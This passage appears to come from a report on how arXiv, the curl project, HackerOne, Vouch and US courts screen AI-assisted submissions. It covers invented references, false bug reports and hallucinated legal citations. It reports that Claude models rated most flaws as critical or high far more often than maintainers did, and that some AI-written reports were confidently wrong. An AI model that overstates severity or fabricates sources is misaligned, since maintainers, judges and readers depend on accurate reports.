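arXiv imposes the penalty only after a moderator flags the violation and a section chair confirms the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to daily.dev. Readers can also file complaints about papers that are already online. Dietterich's announcement required authors returning from a ban to get each new paper through peer review before posting it. But Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

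arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. If one member posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish that person, though it may suspend them as well. For its largest teams, arXiv thus still depends on an institution to police its members.

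### How many invented references get through

The ban came soon after researchers estimated how often invented references reach the scientific literature. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, saw a direct connection between the two, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang, Ginsparg and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess above it.

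| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Three of the collections are preprint servers. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives journal articles that had already passed peer review, and it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

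arXiv's rules on surveys and on authors returning from a ban both rely on peer review elsewhere. Reviewers may catch other faults in those papers, but they seem to miss most of the invented references for which arXiv suspends people.

Another audit found far fewer fabricated references in journals. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues identified 4,406 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 22,000, compared with the PubMed Central estimate of about one in 370 for August 2025. The audits cover different periods, and Topaz's team counted references it had identified as fabricated, while the PubMed Central estimate is a statistical excess. The true number in journals is therefore quite uncertain, though both audits date the sharp rise to mid-2024. Publishers had taken no action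 on more than 98% of the papers Topaz's team found.

arXiv's moderators do reject a disproportionate share of the worst papers. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate of invented references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, which was 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. Even so, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected those manuscripts for other faults.

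The study gives arXiv some reason to be wary of newcomers. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors who had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than those of comparable papers. But their output then grew so much that the gap had closed by 2025. Many of them have probably posted on arXiv already, so a rule for first-time submitters will not affect them.

### Who the endorsement rule shuts out

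arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know, such as a thesis supervisor. Failing that, they can look up related papers, where a link on each abstract page shows which authors may endorse. A doctoral student may need to send only one email, but someone outside a university often has to persuade a stranger.

An independent researcher with a disability published an exchange with arXiv's support staff as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher had asked for an accommodation and proposed that arXiv accept such papers provisionally and review them itself. By the researcher's account, staff did not address the proposal. They replied, "we cannot make exceptions," and said arXiv kept no list of endorsers beyond what its site showed. The researcher argues that US disability law required arXiv, then run by Cornell University, to discuss an accommodation.

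The exchange took place between 11 and 16 January 2026, just before the change. People without an institutional address generally needed an endorser already, so the new rule did not remove an option this researcher had. It may still have made finding an endorser harder for them, because newcomers at universities now compete for the same endorsers' time.

arXiv defends endorsement as much less costly than peer review, which helps it stay free for authors and readers. It also points out that anyone who fails to get an endorsement can post the paper on their own website or send it to a journal. A website does not offer arXiv's readership, however, and a journal may take months to decide.

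The rule also depends on endorsers who have little time to read. Monperrus gets many requests, and AI has increased their number. Monperrus asks strangers for a complete draft and a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, then skims the draft and runs an automated AI review, because reading every paper in depth would take too long. These checks go beyond what arXiv asks of an endorser. But the LinkedIn badge confirms only the applicant's identity, and an applicant can run a similar AI review beforehand and revise the paper until it passes, as authors do with a journal's screen in Fourie's model.

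Applicants also need only one endorsement, so the least careful endorser can matter most. Suppose an unqualified applicant asks ten people, each of whom has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

arXiv tells applicants not to send requests to large numbers of people and asks endorsers to report refusals, which it records as negative votes. These measures help only if applicants comply and endorsers bother to report.

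### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist, welcomed the suspension rule as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell papers and authorship. But she told Times Higher Education that science has many rules and few ways of enforcing them.

The study of invented references found them spread thinly over many papers, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. The share of arXiv papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. At arXiv's 2025 average of about 23,700 submissions a month, the larger increase comes to more than 850 papers a month. A section chair would have to confirm the evidence in each paper before arXiv could suspend anyone over it. If chairs confirm only a few cases, the penalty won't deter many authors.

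The evidence may also become rarer without authors becoming more careful. Software can already check whether a reference exists, so a careless author can remove the invented ones in minutes. A real reference that does not support the claim it is cited for is much harder to detect. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's detection tools have a short useful life because AI changes and users adapt. TNW calls the ban a modest penalty and looks to peer review and institutional oversight to address the problems that the ban cannot.

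### What happened to submissions afterwards

Submissions kept rising after all three rules. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions for September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Sigurðsson says that rejection rates have also risen, and that the number of papers held for review has risen even faster.

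These totals combine newcomers with established authors, so they do not show that the endorsement rule failed. A proper test would compare the number of first-time submitters, and how often moderators rejected their papers, before and after January. But much of the growth comes from people the rule does not affect. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author, and Dietterich told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up much of the moderators' time.

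On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. The limit is the same regardless of reputation. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

In the first month of the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. As telescoper (2026) points out, members of a large collaboration can get around it by taking turns submitting.

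## Bug reports and the reporter's track record

Software maintainers have an advantage over arXiv's moderators, because they can often test a claim by running the program. When a security report describes conditions that make a program misbehave, a maintainer can recreate them and see what happens. But this takes hours of skilled work, so some projects try to save time by looking at who sent the report. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes how many reports curl receives and what happens to them.

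### What a false report costs

When a report arrives, curl's security team first has to find out whether the problem is real. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the team's seven experienced maintainers question the reporter and run any test code that came with the report. This takes a few hours to several days and usually involves more than one maintainer. Most reports turn out not to describe a security problem. If one does, the team and the reporter agree on the problem's severity and work out a patch. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), the team must also trace when the flaw entered the code and write a public advisory. Each confirmed flaw gets an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

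A false report can take a long time to dismiss if it looks good. On 28 December 2023, a user reported that curl had a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. The report was detailed and well written, and proposed a fix. The user was new to Stenberg but had a decent reputation score on HackerOne, the platform where curl received its reports. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw, questioned the user repeatedly and closed the report that afternoon. There was no overflow, and the user's replies looked as if a language model had written them.

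The sender may have spent only a few minutes on the report. Stenberg could not dismiss the claim as quickly, because failing to find a flaw does not prove there isn't one. He noted at the time that crude false reports had never wasted much of the team's time, but better-looking ones had.

The time needed to find a real flaw also depends on the share of reports that are valid. If each report takes three hours to assess, the team spends on average 20 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 hours when 5% are.

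### Why curl stopped paying for reports

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. By the time it ended, the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. For years, slightly more than 15% of reports were valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports and people who tried to make minor findings sound disastrous.

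Security teams had seen similar figures before language models. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports on its platform at 19% and the share at Facebook at 4.6%.

A bounty gives people a reason to send reports that are probably wrong. The average reward was $1,220 per catalogued flaw at the time of Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. A report with a 1% chance of earning that amount is worth about $12 to the sender, which can easily be more than the cost of generating it. If the team rejects it, the sender loses some reputation on HackerOne, but Stenberg considered a single rejection a very small deterrent.

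The payments ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg decided against charging people to submit reports, because international payments are complicated and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Reports dropped substantially after the payments ended, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, at the same time, so either change could explain the drop. Bounties also cannot fully explain why curl had suffered more than other projects. Reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, had stayed flat or declined slightly over the previous year.

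The use of AI was not enough to identify a bad report either, and a ban on AI-assisted reports would have lost curl useful fixes. In September 2025, while curl was still struggling with false reports, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent it a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) credits AI tools with 200 to 300 fixes over the eight to ten months before May 2026.

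### When good reports became the problem

curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. Reports soon became more frequent than ever, but this time many were right. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the valid share at 15–16% again, although nearly every report showed signs of AI.

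| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | About 6 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% |

By these figures, reports roughly doubled between 2025 and spring 2026, but real vulnerabilities rose about sixfold, from at most one every six weeks to about one a week. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as during the entire bounty program. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, adds that about another 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

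Better filtering cannot remove the work of repairing flaws, because when the team rejects an accurate report unread, the flaw stays in the program, where an attacker with similar tools might find it. A reporter's track record can help the team decide what to read first, but it doesn't reduce the number of flaws to repair. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) therefore rejects the advice to disregard AI-generated reports, which he now finds mostly accurate but far too long.

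Curl's maintainers soon had more repairs than they could comfortably handle. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes working more than ever and worrying about his colleagues' health. A single release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

curl's main responses ignored the sender's reputation. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, whoever sent them. Stenberg reports that the maintainers recovered, caught up on other work and had no emergencies. This is weak evidence that the pause was safe, since attackers do not announce what they find. In other projects where Stenberg helps with security, the reports hardly slowed.

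Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws. Curl still handles serious flaws in private. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many AI-generated reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

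### What HackerOne's Signal can and cannot filter

Other projects do filter by reputation. HackerOne awards a reporter points for valid reports and takes points away for bad ones. Its Signal score is the average number of points per report, so it rewards accuracy more than volume. The scale runs from −10, for someone who sends only spam, to 7, for someone whose every report leads to a fix. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice earned 141 points from about 31 reports and Bob earned the same total from about 67, so her Signal is 4.6 and his is 2.09.

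A project can require reporters to have a minimum Signal, based on their last 365 days. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, most programmes have long used 0, which excludes people whose recent record is negative overall. HackerOne recommends 1 for new programmes and those that want fewer reports, and warns that only a minority of active researchers score above 3. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, requires 1, a rule it adopted after receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January.

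People who fall below a project's minimum can still send a total of three trial reports across all the projects whose minimum they miss. They get all three back as soon as any project accepts one of their reports. Otherwise, they must wait 90 days after using the third. Node.js also lets them contact its security team through a chat service. A newcomer with one serious discovery should therefore be able to report it, but one who has used all three trial reports on honest mistakes may have to wait 90 days to report a real finding.

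The score can also be misleading about experts. HackerOne calculates it only for people with more than three closed reports, so someone who finds one serious flaw a year may never get a score. It leaves out flaws that people report elsewhere, such as by email. The 365-day window makes the score a better guide to someone's current work, much as recent Kaggle medals predict results better than old ones. But it also excludes the whole record of anyone who takes a year off.

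A more serious gap is that reports a project closes as "informative" do not affect Signal. curl has used this label for ordinary bugs, and now uses it for minor vulnerabilities that the reporter must post on GitHub instead. A researcher could send curl dozens of ordinary bugs described as vulnerabilities without lowering their Signal, or dozens of real minor flaws without raising it. These reports now make up much of the maintainers' work.

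Neither HackerOne nor Node.js gives figures on how many false reports a minimum Signal has stopped or how many real flaws it has delayed. Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and other settings could not keep bad reports out of curl's bounty. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that projects have options besides ending their bounties, but that these may be harder for open-source projects to use. HackerOne could measure the effect of a minimum by comparing how often trial reports and other reports are valid.

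### Vouching before a newcomer contributes

Signal uses a record from other projects, while Vouch relies on a decision by someone in the project itself. Mitchell Hashimoto designed Vouch to deal with worthless AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Under its basic rule, nobody can contribute until someone already in the project vouches for them (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*).

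Hashimoto's *Vouch* keeps the names of approved contributors in a text file. When someone submits a change, the software checks the file for their name and can automatically close the submission if it isn't there. People with permission to edit the project's code are exempt, and they can block someone by "denouncing" them. Like Ma, Hashimoto thinks AI removed the effort that used to keep most unqualified people out.

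Each project decides how a newcomer earns approval. On GitHub, a newcomer can open a discussion about the change they want to make, and a maintainer can approve them with a one-word comment. This could take less time than reading a finished pull request, but it favours people who are good at introducing themselves. It would turn away a skilled programmer who wants to fix one bug and move on, or one who has to wait weeks for a reply. A project can lose fewer of these programmers by letting anyone contribute unless they are on the denounced list, but then a careless stranger can contribute until someone notices.

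The maintainer's approval covers the person, not the particular change. A contributor who earned approval with careful work can later submit AI output they haven't read, and a patient attacker can earn approval too. Vouch doesn't automatically penalise a maintainer who approves someone careless, so the maintainer may have little at stake.

Projects can import one another's lists, so that a newcomer approved by one is automatically welcome at others. This saves newcomers from starting again at each project, but it also spreads mistakes, including hasty denunciations. If ten projects copy one maintainer's approval, they still have only one person's judgment. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes an index that combines the lists into a score for each person and gives popular projects more weight. But a project's popularity does not show how carefully its maintainers check people before vouching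 for them.

Hashimoto calls Vouch experimental and gives no figures on its effects. Vouch could reduce bad submissions just by reducing all submissions, so a fair test would also count the useful changes a project lost. curl instead relies on about 200 automated jobs to test a proposed code change before any maintainer has to look at it. Stenberg says pull requests have caused curl far less trouble than security reports.

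### What Anthropic checks before it reports a flaw

An individual can take years to build a track record, but a famous company already has a reputation when it submits its first bug report. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source programs for flaws and reports what they find to the maintainers.

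People originally checked the findings before they were reported. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report for the maintainer. But the firms cannot check flaws as fast as the models find them. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
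| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 63% of the reports that maintainers received had therefore not gone through an outside firm. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed each finding, and that Anthropic will agree on a manageable pace with the maintainers before sending a large batch. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. A report from Anthropic may now describe a flaw that a specialist has reproduced or one that nobody has examined,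 so a maintainer needs to know which.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total and gave priority to the most severe, so the figure doesn't measure how often the unchecked reports are right. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

### Why so few of the flaws are fixed

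*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger of findings and is much less favourable. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total in the same period.

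The 217 understates the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic knows of 629 flaws that maintainers have released a fix for, but only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have fixed about 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them, depending on the count. By the broader count, the share has doubled since May, when Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's figures as 97 patched out of 1,596 reported. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products in the review.

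Maintainers may leave a real flaw unfixed because they are too busy or reasonably consider it unimportant, so a low repair rate doesn't prove that the reports are wrong. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Anthropic's Claude models rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If almost every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

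KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project, checks every finding before sending it, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The comparison is rough because the two projects scan different software, but it suggests that a sender can improve its results by doing more of the checking itself.

### Whether maintainers trust the name or the evidence

Anthropic's figures do not show why maintainers accepted any of these reports. A report counts as "acknowledged" if a maintainer replies to it, even to disagree. Most of the evidence about how maintainers weigh Anthropic's name comes from curl, whose team judged each report on its evidence.

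In May 2026, Mythos produced five findings about curl, all labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, curl's team accepted one, as a low-severity vulnerability. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete, reproducible demonstration. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Anthropic was the company involved in both cases, and curl's maintainers responded according to what they could verify.

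On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a report and a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg describes how the maintainers assessed each one.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the flaw the report described. Of all the reports, 11% identified vulnerabilities, which is below curl's average for the year, but 91% identified real bugs of any kind, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic reports for its reviewed findings. Much of the disagreement over Glasswing may therefore come from what each side counts as a valid finding. VulnCheck's review used curl's interim results, when the team had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, and did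 not include how many of those 19 were real bugs.

Anthropic's name may still have drawn some attention to its reports. curl volunteered for the scanner, but might not have accepted 45 reports at once from an unknown reporter. Other maintainers asked Anthropic for all its unchecked findings, and may have done so because they trusted the company or because they wanted the test cases. An experiment could test the name's effect by sending maintainers equally well-documented reports under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with their economics paper.

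At curl, a company's fame has also been a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it will find. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find any more vulnerabilities in curl. The next day he counted 29 reports from Aisle, a much less famous security company. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) is Aisle's own account of the episode. By October, Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other person or group, and its employees had contributed dozens of code changes. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises Aisle's accurate findings and the skilled people behind them. Aisle earned its reputation with curl's maintainers through work they had checked themselves.

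## Court filings and the lawyer's signature

Most legal briefs argue that earlier court decisions support the client. To check this, someone has to find each decision, read it and compare it with the lawyer's description, whereas curl's maintainers can test a bug report by running code. Judges seldom do all of this checking themselves. They rely on the lawyer's duty of honesty, the lawyer's signature and an opponent who wants to find mistakes.

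### What a lawyer certifies by signing

American lawyers owe courts a duty of candour. Alabama's version, which is typical, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a court. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) notes that a lawyer who files AI fabrications without checking them may be negligent or reckless but perhaps not "knowing", in which case the rule would not apply.

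Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done when signing. A lawyer who cites nonexistent cases can't use an honest belief that they were real as a defence, or point to real cases that happen to support the same argument, which the court dismissed as a "stroke of pure luck".

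Unlike a journal's acceptance of a paper, a signature gives the judge only the submitter's word, backed by the threat of punishment.

The other side's lawyers provide the outside check on a brief, since their client pays them to attack it and benefits if the judge rejects it. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes a case in which lawyers for Walmart and an electric-bike maker searched three legal databases and Google for the cases the plaintiffs had cited, and could find some of them only on ChatGPT. Peer reviewers, by contrast, are volunteers who gain nothing by catching an invented reference, which may help explain why most invented references in bioRxiv preprints survived into the published papers. But opposing lawyers are partisan, so the judge must still verify their accusations, and their side needs enough time and money to look.

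*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. The plaintiff's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely for standing by the fakes instead of correcting them.

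### How many invented citations courts have found

*Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, reports 367 federal cases involving AI-generated errors in 2025 and more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026, though it also gives the second figure as more than 220. At that pace, 2026 would have about 900 cases, around two and a half times as many as 2025.

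Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

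These counts include only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin's database also doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm. It therefore can't give an error rate for any type of firm, or even show which type makes more mistakes. Suppose large and small firms each file 1,000 briefs, and ten from large firms and twenty from small firms cite invented cases. If opponents catch eight of the ten but only four of the twenty, a count of detected errors by firm size would show twice as many from large firms, although small firms made twice as many mistakes.

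Detection may also be getting harder. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. An opponent who looks up only the case name will find a real case and may stop there.

### How two safeguards failed at Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell is among the most prestigious law firms in the United States. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, a partner wrote to the judge to apologise. The letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), admits that the motion contained AI hallucinations and describes two internal safeguards that should have stopped them.

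The first safeguard was the firm's AI policy. It required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and to check every citation and answer the tools gave them. The training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The second safeguard was a general review of citations, which should have caught mistakes whatever their cause. The reviewers missed the material the AI invented and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, whose errors range from wrong page numbers to misquoted sources.

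Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, found the errors. It is also a well-known firm, with the staff to check a motion closely. A smaller opponent might have missed the errors, and the judge might then have relied on the motion.

The bad motion shows that a recipient cannot treat a strict policy as evidence that someone followed it, though one motion cannot show how often the firm's safeguards work. The firm's concern for its reputation was clearer afterwards, when it reviewed all its other filings in the case, reported even clerical errors, and telephoned its opponents to apologise.

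### Gordon Rees's repeated trouble

Gordon Rees has more than 1,600 lawyers in over 80 offices, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). The firm had required its staff to verify AI-generated material since June 2023. In July 2025, one of its lawyers was representing a former supplier to a bankrupt Alabama hospital. At two hearings, Judge Christopher Hawkins told her that the regulations she cited did not support her argument. She then filed a motion asking him to reconsider his rulings. By then he was sceptical enough to check the motion's citations himself, and found that many were false or misleading. Two opponents separately sent him lists of the same kinds of errors.

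The lawyer responded with filings that contained more mistakes and reused an invented quotation, attributing it to a different case. When Hawkins asked whether anyone had used AI to prepare the motion, she said no. She later admitted this was untrue.

Gordon Rees paid all $55,721.20 of its opponents' legal fees. It also reviewed about 2,700 documents the lawyer had prepared, found another AI hallucination in a Georgia case, and made citation checks mandatory throughout the firm. But it had no record that the lawyer had ever acknowledged its AI policy. The bankruptcy courts' version of Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but Hawkins declined to sanction the firm because he found that it had taken reasonable steps before and after the problem came to light. He formally reprimanded the lawyer and revoked her permission to appear in his court.

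Thirteen days after that order, another federal judge criticised a Gordon Rees filing. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that several citations did not support the points beside them, and a warning not to file AI-hallucinated cases. The firm may have written the brief before introducing its new checks, so this does not prove that they had failed. In February 2026, opponents in a third case accused the firm of inventing quotations and reversing the meaning of decisions, though their brief does not directly blame AI.

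Gordon Rees has 1,600 lawyers and files many briefs, so several incidents need not mean that it is less careful than its rivals. Opposing lawyers may still treat it as less careful, and Above the Law expects them to examine every citation from the firm for a long time. If they do, careless lawyers at the firm will be more likely to get caught, but careful ones will also face suspicion because of colleagues they may never have met.

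### When two signatures amount to no check

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in three filings. Four of the citations came from the city's lawyers and two from the plaintiff's. Neither side had reported the other's fake citations.

Each side had a lead lawyer from another state. An out-of-state lawyer may appear in the Mississippi court only with a local lawyer, who formally vouches for the outsider as a sponsor and remains responsible for the conduct of the case. The court's order calls local lawyers the "gateway" to the state's courts. Both local lawyers had put their names to filings they had not reviewed.

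| Lawyer | What the court found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lead lawyer | Drafted a filing with AI and did not check its citations | $2,500 |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| City's lead lawyer | Did research with AI and ignored her own firm's rule on checking it | $3,500 |
| City's local lawyer | Had let the lead lawyer add his signature to filings he had not read | $1,000 |

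Neither local lawyer knew that their colleague was using AI. Nobody had checked the citations, even though two signatures on a filing suggest that two people checked it.

The court removed all four lawyers from the case, barred the two lead lawyers from practising before it for two years, and referred all four to disciplinary bodies. It had already cancelled the trial planned for March, and both clients had to look for new lawyers.

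Other judges have refused to treat extra signatures as a formality. In a 2026 patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with invented citations had violated Rule 11. The order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) states that a supervising lawyer should at least read every pleading and check its citations. If judges enforce this consistently, a senior lawyer's signature could become better evidence that a second person has done some checking.

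### Whether judges check famous firms less

The orders and counts described here do not show whether judges spend less time on citations from firms with good reputations, though it would be natural for a busy judge to do so.

Two of the cases show that filings from prominent lawyers are sometimes checked. Hawkins looked up citations from one of the country's largest firms, but only after she had cited regulations that did not fit her argument. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that in July 2026 a Michigan judge looked up a decision cited by lawyers for the federal government and found that it did not exist. But if a judge accepts a famous firm's invented citation and nobody notices, no order will mention it, and a count of court orders will not include it.

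A researcher could test the belief by running a citation checker over every brief filed in one court during a year, then comparing the share of invented citations that judges noticed in briefs from large firms with the share they noticed in briefs from small firms. The comparison would have to account for the opponents, since a large firm facing another large firm gets more scrutiny than one facing a person without a lawyer.

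### Which penalties give lawyers a reason to check

Like any reputational stake, a penalty encourages checking only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of the check. Most fines look too small for this. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and give a monetary amount. If 5% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case and opponents catch half of those, a $3,000 fine costs a lawyer who doesn't check only $75 per brief on average. The database also includes warnings, and many lawyers get no fine.

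Orders to pay the opponent's legal fees are often larger, and they reimburse the people who did the checking. In a Texas bankruptcy case, the other side claimed $29,877 for 44.6 hours of work, and the judge ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay nearly all of it. An opponent who expects to recover such costs has more reason to look for mistakes, so fee awards may raise both the chance that a mistake is caught and the amount the lawyer loses. They can also give firms a reason to supervise their lawyers. In December 2025, an Illinois court ordered a large firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000 for fourteen misrepresentations of the law in one brief.

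In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and awarded the opponents about $95,000 in fees. It ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of those fees for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. It also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, there was evidence that one of the plaintiffs had helped produce the fakes. Without such evidence, dismissal could punish clients for something they could not have prevented.

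A public reprimand names the lawyer, so other courts can act on it. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let a lawyer from the national firm Morgan & Morgan appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him the year before. In another Mississippi case, *Billups*, the court ordered three lawyers to send its sanctions order to the judge in every case they had pending. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) suggests that this could lead those judges to check the lawyers' work more closely. A reprimand that other judges read therefore does more harm to the lawyer and makes a repeat offense more likely to be caught.

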